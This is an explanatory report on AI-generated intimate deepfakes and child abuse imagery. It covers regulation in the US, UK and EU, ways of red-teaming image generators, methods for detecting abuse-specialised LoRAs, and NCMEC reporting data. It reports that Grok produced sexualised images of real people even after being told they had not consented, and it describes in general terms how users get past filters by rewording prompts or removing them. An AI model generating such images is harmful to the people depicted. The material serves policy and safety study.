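Later reports add little to these numbers. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit AI-generated content was still available on Grok's platform, but hosting old images is a different failure from making new ones. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), which is about the UK regulator Ofcom, included the Reuters finding. Readers could mistake this for a new test, but the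 description matches Reuters' January results.

### Lists of adults' own intimate images

People can try to stop an image of themselves from spreading after it has been posted. StopNCII, a free service run by the UK charity SWGfL, lets adults register intimate images of themselves, including synthetic ones. Software on the person's own phone or computer calculates a hash of the image. Only the hash goes to StopNCII, which passes it to participating companies. They compare it with what users post, and can remove a match if it breaks their rules.

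This arrangement avoids asking a distressed person to send an intimate picture to strangers. Companies also learn that the person pictured doesn't want the image shared, which no classifier can determine from the image itself. But nobody at StopNCII sees the image, so staff can't confirm that it is intimate or that it shows the person who registered it. Someone could register an embarrassing but lawful news photograph. Participating companies therefore need to check matches before treating them as abuse, whereas analysts have already viewed the material on NCMEC's list.

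Hash lists are useful against reposting. If a former partner uploads the same picture to several participating platforms, each of them can block it, and the victim doesn't have to find and report every copy. The list doesn't help on platforms that don't take part.

Hash matching can't prevent the first fake, because the victim needs a copy of the image to register it and may not know it exists. Registering one fake also doesn't protect against the next, since a newly generated picture rarely matches one already on the list.

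A rule against sexualising any uploaded photograph covers all of a person's pictures without a list. A register of ordinary photographs that generators refuse to edit would miss many of them, because most people have hundreds of pictures online, many posted by others, and a new photograph wouldn't match any registered one.

NCMEC runs a similar service, Take It Down, for images of people who were under 18 at the time. It's easy to confuse with the US law of the same name.

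### US law: publication and removal

The Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to engage in "knowingly publishing" authentic or synthetic intimate images without consent (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*). This prohibition does not cover someone who makes a fake and keeps it private, although other laws may apply.

The Act's other main part covers platforms. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has enforced it since 19 May 2026. The FTC (2026) says platforms must give people a way to ask them to remove intimate images shared without their consent, and must remove each image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. It also wants platforms to let people track their requests, for example by issuing a report number. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), the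 duty covers websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for users' content, and the civil penalty is $53,088 per violation.

These removal duties begin only after an image is online and somebody has complained. At the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimated rate of 190 a minute, Grok would have produced nearly 550,000 more sexualised images in 48 hours. The Act wouldn't have covered many of them. Reuters notes that it could cover full nudity and explicit sex acts, but much of what Grok made showed people in swimwear. The platform duties came into force four months after the wave of images on X.

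States can act separately. Kapoor reports that California's attorney general opened an investigation in January into whether xAI had broken state law.

### The British case against X

The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to do more before anyone complains. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), they must assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering the most serious kinds, which include intimate image abuse and CSAM. They must also remove such content swiftly once they know about it. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to have the service blocked in the UK.

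On 12 January 2026, Ofcom opened its investigation into the company that runs X. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, records that Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation. The British case is therefore about what X allowed people to encounter and share, even though stopping the images at the generator would have been more effective.

Ofcom also announced its own test of X and Grok for February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled. It gave no results from the test in its October update on the case. By then it had dropped the part of the case about children's access to pornography, at least for now, after X fixed a fault in its age checks. It was still gathering evidence on illegal content and had made no findings. Before it can rule against X, it must issue a provisional decision and let the company respond.

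Other platforms also face a deadline. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Hash matching is an obvious measure to use, and Ofcom had already drafted guidance for services that use it on intimate images.

None of this directly regulates the making of undressing tools. A British lawyer told Reuters that users who create sexualised images without consent can face prosecution, and that xAI might be criminally liable if somebody proved it had deliberately set up its chatbot to make them. In early 2026, the government confirmed plans to ban undressing tools, but Burton's *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes* reported doubts about whether the ban would cover a general-purpose system such as Grok. Grok prompted much of the concern, and a ban limited to tools built for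 undressing people would not cover it.

### The EU's ban on undressing tools

The wording of the EU's new ban can reach general-purpose generators. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, dated 8 July 2026, added the ban to the AI Act. It covers AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or CSAM, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*.

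The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) describes the ban that negotiators agreed in May. A company may not put an AI system on the EU market for the purpose of making such images. It also may not put one on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent them, whatever the system's main purpose. The second prohibition is the important one for image generators, because it applies even if most customers make harmless images. The ban also covers deployers, meaning those who use an AI system.

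*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards. The term "adequate" doesn't specify an error rate, so regulators will have to decide how often a generator may fail. Reuters' results suggest an easy first case, since a system that complies with most requests after being told there is no consent would probably fail any reasonable test. A system that fails once in several hundred attempts would be much harder to judge. Euronews (2026) reports that companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and that national authorities can remove unsafe products from the market. The rules also apply to developers outside the EU that offer their services there.

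The EU's case about the earlier images falls under the Digital Services Act, an older law that covers platforms. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced the case on 26 January. It examines whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service. At the time, an official said X's fixes had not convinced the Commission, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The case was still undecided in early December, when Vergnolle asked whether Europe needed a new ban or better enforcement of its existing rules. The two aren't really alternatives, because the older law applies to X as a platform, while the ban also applies to a generator with no social network attached.

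Enforcing the ban will be difficult. *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reports that on the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep undressing apps from spreading on their platforms. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the biggest undressing sites were still online that day. Millions of people in the EU still visit them, and outsiders can't verify the sites' safeguards without trying to make the images that the safeguards are supposed to prevent. The Reuters reporters could do this fairly safely because they used pictures of themselves and stopped short of nudity.

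## Testing the safeguards against deliberate misuse

People who want to misuse an image generator can keep rewording blocked requests and may need only one to succeed, so a filter's average error rate on a fixed set of prompts is not enough to show how well it stops them. Testers therefore imitate these users, a practice the industry calls red teaming. The most direct way to test for sexual images of children is to try to generate them, which would be a crime for nearly everyone who might run the test.

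### Many attempts at a low failure rate

Take the failure rates that OpenAI reported in September for sexual-content prompts on three of its image models. If every attempt had the same chance of success, independent of the others, this is how likely a user would be to get at least one prohibited picture:

| Failure rate per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
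| 0.52% | 5% | 41% | 93% |
| 1.04% | 10% | 65% | 99.5% |
| 2.07% | 19% | 88% | over 99.9% |

A lower rate still helps on a hosted service, because a user needs about four times as many attempts at 0.52% as at 2.07%, and each attempt risks detection.

Real attempts aren't independent, though, and an average failure rate doesn't show how the failures are distributed. Two services could each fail on 1% of prompts, one at random and the other by blocking 99 kinds of request and always failing on one other kind. A user who wants 20 prohibited pictures would need about 2,000 attempts at the first service. At the second, the same user would need about 50 attempts to find the kind of request that gets through and 19 more to get the rest of the pictures.

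*Position*, a conference paper by Kale and colleagues on open problems, notes that offenders work together to get around safeguards, so many people can use a weak spot that one of them finds. But a single weak spot is also easier to repair if the developer's testers find it first. A test report should therefore give the failure rate for each kind of request, especially the highest rate.

### What a test report should state

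The Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* says that good testing is, among other things, realistic, rigorous and informed by experts. Readers can't easily judge those qualities, but they can check whether a test report states who did the testing, how many attempts they made, what they counted as a success and which safeguards were on.

Who tests the safeguards affects both the skill and the independence of the testing. A developer's own staff have the best access but work for the company whose product they are judging. Outsiders are more independent, but Kale and colleagues point out that companies may have little incentive to give them the access they need. Neither group necessarily knows how offenders behave, and prompts written by safety staff may not resemble the ones offenders use.

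The number of attempts matters most when none of them succeed. If 100 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. At that rate, another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one prohibited image.

A report also has to state what its failure rate counts. Suppose testers try 200 prompts five times each and get 12 prohibited pictures, all from the same four prompts. The failure rate is 1.2% if the report counts pictures and 2% if it counts prompts. An offender would care about the success rate of those four prompts, which is 60%.

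What testers count as a failure can change a result just as much. A tester who counts swimwear edits of real people will report far more failures than one who counts only nudity. Testing the model alone shows what it can draw, while testing the whole service also covers the checks on requests and outputs. The test date also matters, because a developer can change a hosted service overnight.

Reuters tested xAI's Grok, a leading closed-weight service, in 2026 and still obtained sexualised images of real people. xAI dismissed the findings.

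*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit by Daffalla, Chao and Zeng of 155 services that swap one person's face onto another picture. When the auditors asked for swaps into nude images, 70% of the services complied. The other 30% had some kind of guardrail that led to a refusal, but a refusal doesn't show that the guardrail would withstand repeated attempts. The 70% figure isn't an estimate for general-purpose generators, whose developers may screen requests very differently.

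### Who may run the direct test

The direct test for CSAM would be to ask a generator for it and count how often it complied. *Position* sets out who may do what, mainly from a US perspective:

| | Access CSAM | Use hash lists | Train on CSAM | Generate CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | No | No | No | No |
| AI developers and providers | Rarely | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Reporting hotlines | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
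| Law enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In rare cases, a company may be allowed to turn CSAM found on its own platform into embeddings and train a detector on them. Direct access to CSAM requires a partnership with a hotline or the police, such as OpenAI's with NCMEC. But a hotline can't lawfully test what a generator will make. Police forces can, though *Position* warns that they may lack the money or technical expertise.

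There is also no public benchmark, meaning a standard set of test cases that every developer could run and report results on. Developers say they either test with harmless substitutes or don't do this kind of testing.

Kale and colleagues list 15 open research problems, five for each stage of a model's life:

| Stage | Open problems |
|---|---|
| Training | What partial cleaning of data achieves; stopping a model from combining children with sexual content; resisting harmful further training; limiting testers' exposure to abuse images; making watermarks hard to remove or fake |
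| Release | Detecting harmful prompts and outputs; assessing models automatically; standardising assessments; publishing safeguards without helping offenders; reaching hobbyist developers |
| Maintenance | Finding models and services optimised for abuse; making a model unlearn a subject; protecting people's pictures from unwanted edits; securing AI agents; letting outsiders assess safeguards |

They mark ten of the 15 as limited by restrictions on evaluation. A researcher who invented a promising defence might therefore have no lawful way to test whether it works. Watermarks are on the list because a hidden mark can help investigators trace a picture to the model that made it.

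A public benchmark would also have limits. Kale and colleagues warn that a fixed set of tests soon goes out of date as offenders change their methods, and that a safety score may partly reflect how capable a model is. *Position* prioritizes problems involving open models, because most AI-generated abuse material currently comes from those models.

### Britain's testing defence

Britain has begun to create a legal route for testers. Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies that wanted to test whether a model could make CSAM or non-consensual intimate images were legally blocked or faced significant legal risk, so they couldn't find out when their safeguards failed. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that the government wanted technology companies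 and child safety charities to be able to test models before release.

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the government make regulations that give authorised testers a defence against certain criminal charges, including making indecent images of children and creating fake intimate images of adults. Testers could investigate whether somebody had made or adapted a system to produce prohibited material, and whether an ordinary system could be used to produce it. The government may attach conditions to an authorisation, make it a crime to break them, charge fees and withdraw the authorisation.

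Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only gives ministers the power to set up the scheme. Mai and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, wrote in November that the defence was not yet operational. The section also doesn't require developers to submit models for testing or testers to publish their results, so the scheme could make generators considerably safer without the public seeing any failure rates.

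The same Act creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted for producing child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence did not come into force when the Act became law. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says the offence is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse and won't criminalise AI developers. The offence will make the testing defence more important, because researchers who study these models have to possess them. The factsheet says ministers could use the defence to let approved organisations possess them.

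### The uncertain position in the United States

US federal law has no equivalent exemption. Mai and colleagues say that it prohibits making and distributing synthetic CSAM, but the Constitution limits the prohibition. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that wholly synthetic images are protected speech unless they are obscene or show an identifiable child. Congress responded in 2003 with a law against obscene synthetic images. Whether an image is obscene depends partly on community standards and on whether it has serious artistic, scientific or other value.

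A tester can't know before an image appears whether a court would call it obscene or whether it will resemble a real child, so a company's lawyers are unlikely to approve thousands of test attempts.

In October 2026 a federal appeals court added to the uncertainty with its decision in *United States v. Anderegg*, described in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026). The court held that the constitution protects a person's private possession of AI-generated abuse images at home if the images show no real person and never leave the house. The judge invited the Supreme Court to revisit the precedents behind the decision. Because the ruling concerns private possession at home, it offers little obvious protection to a company generating images on its servers.

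State exemptions don't protect testers from federal law. Mai and colleagues list no state exemption for testing, but Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that some states, including Arkansas, allow adversarial testing in their possession laws. Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, told the publication that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs". She wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour that would protect companies from prosecution for this kind of testing.

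Tests involving adults face fewer federal obstacles because the Take It Down Act covers publishing intimate images but not making them. State laws vary.

### What lawful substitutes can prove

Researchers and developers have several ways to test part of the problem lawfully:

| Substitute | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless proxy concepts | Whether a model can combine two subjects it learned separately | Whether it combines children and sexual content as easily |
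| Separate tests for adult nudity and for ordinary pictures of children | Whether a model can draw each subject | Whether safeguards would block the combination |
| Photographs of consenting adults | Whether a service will sexualise a real adult | How it treats children |
| Abuse images held by an expert body | How often a classifier misses real CSAM | What a generator will produce |
| Examining a model without generating images | Whether somebody has specialised it for CSAM | Whether an unspecialised model can make CSAM |

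Proxy tests, such as generating images of children wearing glasses in the filtering experiment, are best for comparing defences. If a defence can't stop a harmless combination, nobody should assume it will stop the illegal one. Success with a proxy is much weaker evidence than failure. Mai and colleagues warn that a model may represent the real material differently and that offenders may adapt models in ways the proxy experiment doesn't imitate.

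Testing a model on each concept separately is most informative when the model fails one of the tests. Mai and colleagues cite research in which a model's ability to combine concepts depended on its abilities with the individual concepts, multiplied together. A model that really can't draw nudity should therefore be bad at combining it with anything else. Most large generators can draw children, so the nudity test usually matters more. But a model can behave differently in a product that combines several functions, such as drawing and editing, so testers also need to test the whole product.

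Photographs of consenting adults are an unusually good substitute for photographs of victims, because they present the service with nearly the same task. The tester can also state in the request that the person hasn't consented, as the Reuters reporters did.

Expert bodies can supply the missing evidence about detectors, since hotlines may run a classifier on verified abuse images. They could also help validate proxy experiments, which Mai and colleagues suggest that organisations authorised under section 111 repeat on real material. Other researchers could then use a proxy with more confidence if the models that did badly on it also did badly on the real test, and stop using it if the two results were unrelated. Someone would still have to look at some of the pictures, which *Position* notes can cause trauma.

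### Assessing a model without generating an image

In July 2026 researchers from MIT and Thorn announced a way to test for one kind of abuse capability without generating any images. Their paper, *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar and colleagues), covers LoRAs, which are small add-on files that specialise an image generator for a particular subject or style. Most LoRAs are harmless, but offenders make and share some that are specialised for CSAM.

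The researchers call their method Gaussian probing. They attach the add-on to its generator and feed in random noise without a prompt. They record the activity in the generator's internal layers and stop before it produces an image. They then average the recordings to get a numerical summary of how the add-on changes the generator's behaviour. A classifier trained on add-ons with known purposes uses this summary to classify a new add-on as harmful or harmless.

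According to the paper's abstract, the method reliably distinguished harmful add-ons, including those specialised for CSAM, from benign ones. It did better than classifiers that used only the raw numbers stored in the file, and it still worked after the researchers rescaled those numbers, a simple way of disguising an add-on. The researchers accessed the CSAM add-ons through organisations authorised to hold them. The WebWire press release *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* says the method identified models adapted for CSAM with 100% accuracy.

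A perfect score means less if the researchers tested only a few add-ons. If they tested 30 and the method caught them all, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 90%. False alarms matter too, because users of one large hosting site trained hundreds of thousands of LoRAs in a single month, according to the paper. Suppose a site screened 300,000, of which 300 were specialised for CSAM, and the method caught all 300 but wrongly flagged 1% of the others. It would raise about 3,300 flags, and only one in 11 would be correct. The method would still be very useful, because staff could review 3,300 files but not 300,000.

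The press release describes the method as determining whether a model can produce CSAM, but the method in the paper tests the narrower question of whether somebody trained an add-on directly on the harmful category. A general-purpose generator that nobody has specialised may still be able to combine children with sexual content, and so may several add-ons used together. The method is a promising way to screen uploads to a hosting site, but it can't replace a red-team test of a company's own generator, and it doesn't test output filters.

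Another group, supported by the UK AI Security Institute, has worked on the same task. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) looks for signs of specialisation in the numbers stored in the add-on. Testing both methods on the same files would be valuable because Suriyakumar and colleagues found raw numbers less reliable than internal responses.

### When the user can leave out the filter

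The developer of an open-weight model can supply an output filter with it, but the filter's detection rate is irrelevant if the user leaves the filter out. Developers often ask people to give contact details and accept rules before downloading a model. Mai and colleagues note that this can record who obtained the model but can't control what they do with it. Repeated attempts are risky on a hosted service, which can block requests and close accounts, but someone running the model on a private computer can make 500 attempts overnight without anyone noticing.

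When users can remove an open-weight model's filter, protection depends on the model itself and on the sites that host it. A developer can filter the training data or train the model to avoid sexual images, but further training can undo much of this. A useful test report would therefore give the model's failure rate without a filter, and again after a modest amount of further training. Results with the filter on apply only to users who keep it.

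Hosting sites can make harmful versions harder to find. *Position* reports that these sites mostly remove a model only after somebody has flagged it. Some also block files on a list of known abusive models, but these lists use exact hashes, so they miss slightly altered files. Assessing models without generating images could let a site check each upload before anyone else downloads it.

Mai and colleagues cite a study that found about 35,000 add-on model variants on public hosting sites that could make non-consensual images of particular people. Someone who suspects that a model was built to depict them can't easily prove it. Testing the model by generating pictures could create new intimate images of the victim. Current methods that avoid generating pictures can recognise a category of content, such as CSAM, but can't identify whom a model was trained to show.

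The new British offence gives sites a reason to act on reports. A site isn't liable for an abusive generator that a user uploaded if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly once it finds out. This protects honest hosts, but it also means that a site that never checks its uploads faces fairly little legal risk.

Offenders can also avoid the large sites. The UK government's factsheet says the Internet Watch Foundation found an anonymous web page linking to models adapted to depict 128 named victims of child sexual abuse. Screening by mainstream hosts can make such models harder for casual users to find, but it wouldn't have removed that page.

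## Reviewing and reporting what is flagged

A software flag is only a suspicion, so someone normally has to look at the image, decide what it is, and send the authorities enough information to act on. US companies report to NCMEC's online system, the CyberTipline, which received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

### From a flag to a report

Coop, ROOST's free review tool, follows the usual order of human review before reporting. According to ROOST's *Child Safety (NCMEC)*, the software sends suspected CSAM to a separate queue that only administrators and certain moderators can open. A reviewer checks the image and, if it appears to be CSAM, reports it from within the tool.

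An image generator can withhold a flagged picture before anyone reviews it, but if the picture is already public, the company has to take it down without destroying the evidence. Under US law, a report to the CyberTipline also counts as a request to preserve the reported content for one year, up from 90 days before 2024. The company must store the files securely and may keep them longer, as PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A* summarises. Coop doesn't preserve the files itself, but ROOST says it can alert the company's own storage system after a report if the company has set this up. Otherwise, the company could report an image and then lose it in a routine deletion.

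A company must report an apparent offence "as soon as reasonably possible" once it has "actual knowledge" of it, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers*. The law doesn't require companies to search for abuse material. It is less clear whether a classifier's flag that nobody has reviewed counts as actual knowledge.

A company with at least 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $850,000 for a first failure to report and $1 million for a later one. For smaller companies, the maximums are $600,000 and $850,000. Counsel Stack's *18 U.S.C. § 2258B* largely protects a company that reports from lawsuits and criminal charges over the report, unless it acted with intentional misconduct, malice or recklessness. Companies therefore have good reason to report too much rather than too little. They also have little legal reason to report well, because the law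 leaves the contents of a report to the company's "sole discretion".

### What police can use

NCMEC calls a report a referral if it contains enough for police to act on, which usually means details of the user, the image and a possible location for the child or the offender. It calls the others informational. In 2025 it made more than 18.8 million referrals and classed more than 4.5 million reports as informational. Some informational reports are of widely shared images that NCMEC has already received many times, so companies aren't to blame for all of them.

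More than 10% of companies' reports to NCMEC in 2025 didn't contain enough information to work out where the offence took place, so NCMEC couldn't choose a police force to send them to. An IP address usually gives a rough location, but many customers of one provider may share it. Several companies have therefore started to include the port number, which helps the provider identify the right customer.

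A report from an image generator should also include the prompt, any uploaded picture and the output, so that investigators can see whether the user started from a photograph of a real child. The developer should state that its model made the image, since it knows this for certain. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while companies had labelled just over 11,000, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. NCMEC presents the gap as a failure by the companies. That is fair for companies reporting their own generators' output, but a social network may not know how a user's picture was made.

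### The load on reviewers

Coffren (2025), who heads NCMEC's exploited children division, told the Senate that in 2024 its systems alerted staff to more than 1,400 reports a day that suggested a child was in imminent danger. In 2025, NCMEC passed more than 53,000 urgent reports to police, about 145 a day. The figures cover different years, but they suggest that staff have to check roughly ten alerts for each report they pass on.

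The staff also labelled 14.6 million files in 2025, an average of 40,000 a day, with details such as the child's estimated age and whether the abuse was violent. Hash matching then recognises later copies. This saves a great deal of work, because more than half of the images and nearly three quarters of the videos that companies sent in 2025 were duplicates. One child's images have appeared in reports more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Newly generated images are not copies, so each needs its own review.

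Careless reports add to reviewers' workload. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*, TikTok routinely reported material unrelated to child exploitation, and Discord sent adult pornography and graphic gore. NCMEC's staff and police officers had to look at disturbing pictures that had nothing to do with children, which left them less time to review pictures of child exploitation.

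### Amazon's million reports

Amazon uses a separate account, Amazon AI Services, to report material found in data for its AI projects. Amazon filed 30,759 reports through this account in 2024, or 84 a day, according to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. It filed about 380,000 in the first half of 2025, or more than 2,000 a day, and about 1.1 million by the end of the year. These reports came from Amazon's scan of public web data.

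NCMEC told the Senate that police couldn't act on any of the reports because they contained no information about a location or a suspect. It said an Amazon representative had explained that the company's systems were "intentionally designed not to collect or retain" such information. NCMEC also told Pfefferkorn that the reports didn't include the flagged file or even its hash.

Amazon said in its defence that scans of training data "cannot provide the same detail" as tools that check customers' files, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. This is partly right, because a picture collected from the public web has no customer account attached, so Amazon often had no suspect to name. But the picture did come from a web address, which NCMEC can use to ask the host to remove it. NCMEC sent more than 172,000 removal notices in 2025, and the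 images came down after 2.6 days on average. An NCMEC official said that other companies' reports about training data gave more detail on where the material came from, according to MediaPost's *Amazon finds child sex abuse material*.

Amazon eventually had people review the flags. In its April 2026 letter to the Senate, it said it had withdrawn the false positives, which were 99.60% of the total, and had given NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed items where it had them. It also promised more detailed reports. At 250 images a day, the review would have taken one person about 20 years, though many of the false matches were probably obvious at a glance.

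If Amazon had done this review first, NCMEC would have received about 4,400 reports instead of 1.1 million and could have asked hosts to remove the confirmed images much sooner. Some of the addresses may have reached NCMEC more than a year after Amazon found the images.

### How readers misread the totals

NCMEC's reporting form had a single checkbox marked "Generative AI". Companies used it for newly generated abuse images, written requests for them, known abuse images that users had uploaded to chatbots, and photographs found in training data. Amazon ticked it for its training data matches.

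In July 2025 the New York Times reported, under the headline "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet", that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, the newspaper added a correction the next day saying that the total also included attempts to make such images. The corrected description was still wrong. In January 2026 Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material, which meant that at least 78% of the 485,000 didn't.

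Pfefferkorn wrote to NCMEC the same day, asking it to replace the checkbox with more specific options. The letter described all 380,000 of Amazon's reports as known abuse images of real children, which was the natural reading of what Amazon had said. Amazon then found in a review that nearly all of its reports for the year were false matches. Over nine months, the public explanation of these reports changed from AI-generated abuse images to photographs of real victims, and then to mostly harmless pictures.

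In March 2026, Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, was still using the old totals in a letter to NCMEC about its data. He cited 440,419 AI-related reports from the first half of 2025 as an example of how fast such cases were rising, without mentioning that most came from Amazon's scan (Grassley, 2026).

NCMEC published a breakdown for the whole of 2025 in NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), on 31 March. By August it had revised the total on its website:

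| Reports in 2025 | March figures | August figures |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million | Left out |
| CSAM found in training data by other companies | 12,000+ | 12,000+ |
| Users making or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000+ | 7,000+ |
| Users trying to make it with an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000+ | 30,000+ |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file with AI, no text prompt included | 145,000+ | 145,000+ |
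| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | 3,000+ | 3,000+ |
| Role of AI unclear | 133,000+ | 200,000+ |
| Total | 1.5 million+ | 400,000+ |

NCMEC doesn't explain why the unclear group grew. The groups in the March column add up to only about 1.43 million, so NCMEC may have put the missing 70,000 or so reports in the unclear group.

NCMEC also says that more than 182,000 reports involved people possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated CSAM. This is the sum of the 7,000, 30,000 and 145,000 in the table. In about four fifths of these reports, a user gave an AI tool an existing abuse file with no text prompt. That may be a serious crime, but it doesn't establish that the tool produced a new image. Only the group of 7,000 clearly involves finished AI-generated material, and some of those users may only have possessed it.

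Still, Pfefferkorn's conclusion in January that reports of AI-generated CSAM were "very low-volume" now looks too optimistic. Even a small share of the 200,000 unclear reports would add a lot to the 7,000. Also, when people run open-weight models on their own computers, no company is in a position to report them.

In November, EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* reported a calculation by Childlight, a child safety research institute, that AI-related reports had risen by more than 8,400% since 2023. The calculation uses NCMEC's revised total, so it avoids the Amazon error. But it measures growth in reports, and Childlight warns that changes in reporting can look like a surge in abuse images.

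The IWF's count is better evidence of growth because its analysts have confirmed the images. They found 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). Some of that increase could come from analysts searching harder or in different places.

NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it was in the early stages of rebuilding its reporting system, which would take several years. It added that even a better form would depend on what companies chose to enter. Both sides have a point, since Amazon could have explained its reports in the form's free-text box, and NCMEC had known for at least a year that companies used the checkbox in different ways. In June, Senator Jon Ossoff asked NCMEC to define what it means for a report to have a "generative AI nexus" and to separate reports about chatbots from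 those about generated images. He set a deadline of 22 July (Ossoff, 2026).

### The Senate inquiry

On 8 April 2026 Grassley wrote to eight companies that had together filed 81% of the CyberTipline's reports in 2025, asking how they would improve. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* summarises what NCMEC reported in August about their progress.

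| Company | Reports in 2025 | A main complaint from NCMEC | A change NCMEC reported in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly 11 million | Poor reports about enticement and trafficking | More context for police |
| TikTok | Over 3.6 million | Unrelated material | Far less of it |
| Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million | Nothing police could act on | Human review before reporting; files and web addresses included |
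| Snapchat | Over 752,000 | Too little detail about chats | More chat history |
| Discord | Nearly 490,000 | Missing account and location details | Details included or available to police |
| xAI | Over 135,000 | Over 90% originally unusable | User details, locations and image prompts |
| Grindr | Over 111,000 | Only 4% gave any location | Locations included more often |
| Roblox | Over 65,000 | Child victims not identified | Better identification of victims |

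Some of the companies objected, including Meta (2026), which told Grassley it was "disappointed" by NCMEC's description of its reporting. Smaller companies outside the inquiry had similar problems. Invoke AI, which makes image generation software, filed 2,838 reports in 2025, and none contained usable location information.

xAI answered on 22 April. In the reply, Fernández (2026), who handles the company's government affairs in the Americas, said that NCMEC had asked for more detail in late 2025 and that xAI "promptly arranged" a meeting. By 10 January 2026 it had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users with fuller information. Every report since the start of 2026 had included names, email addresses and phone numbers where available, along with data for locating the user. NCMEC's account is less flattering. It says it met xAI's staff about the problem but had to take the matter to X Corp., the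 related company that runs X, before xAI resubmitted the reports.

xAI also said it had already filed more than 127,000 reports in 2026, about three times its daily average for 2025. That could mean more abuse, better detection or both. The letter doesn't say how many of the reports people had confirmed, or how many concerned images that Grok had made. The number of reports isn't a count of offenders either. If the resubmission covered all of the 2025 reports, as NCMEC says, xAI had filed nearly five for each user.

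In August NCMEC said that all eight companies had "significantly" improved their reporting and that police were receiving more reports they could use. NCMEC had criticised these companies harshly a few months earlier, so its approval is some evidence that they improved. But the committee's summary doesn't give the share of reports that police can now use, the obvious measure of improvement. The committee also gives Grassley too much credit in at least one case. It lists xAI's resubmitted reports as a result of the inquiry, although xAI says it finished that work almost two months before Grassley first wrote to NCMEC.

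### What to ask a company

The number of reports a company files is close to useless on its own. An assessor should ask for at least these figures, and Amazon has published most of them for its 2025 scan:

| What to ask for | Why | Amazon's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Items scanned and flagged | To see how much the system flags | "Billions" scanned, 1,098,047 flagged |
| Flags that people confirmed | To calculate precision | 4,376 |
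| Reports withdrawn | To find out whether the company reports before checking | 1,093,671 |
| Time from flag to review, and from review to report | To find backlogs | Not published |
| Source of the flagged material | To separate training data from users' activity | Public web |

The assessor should ask for the longest review times as well as the average, since a short average can hide a few urgent images that waited for weeks. The assessor should also ask how many flags nobody reviewed. Amazon reported in its 2025 transparency report that it took 1.22 days on average to act on notices from hotlines, but that is a different task from reviewing its own flags.

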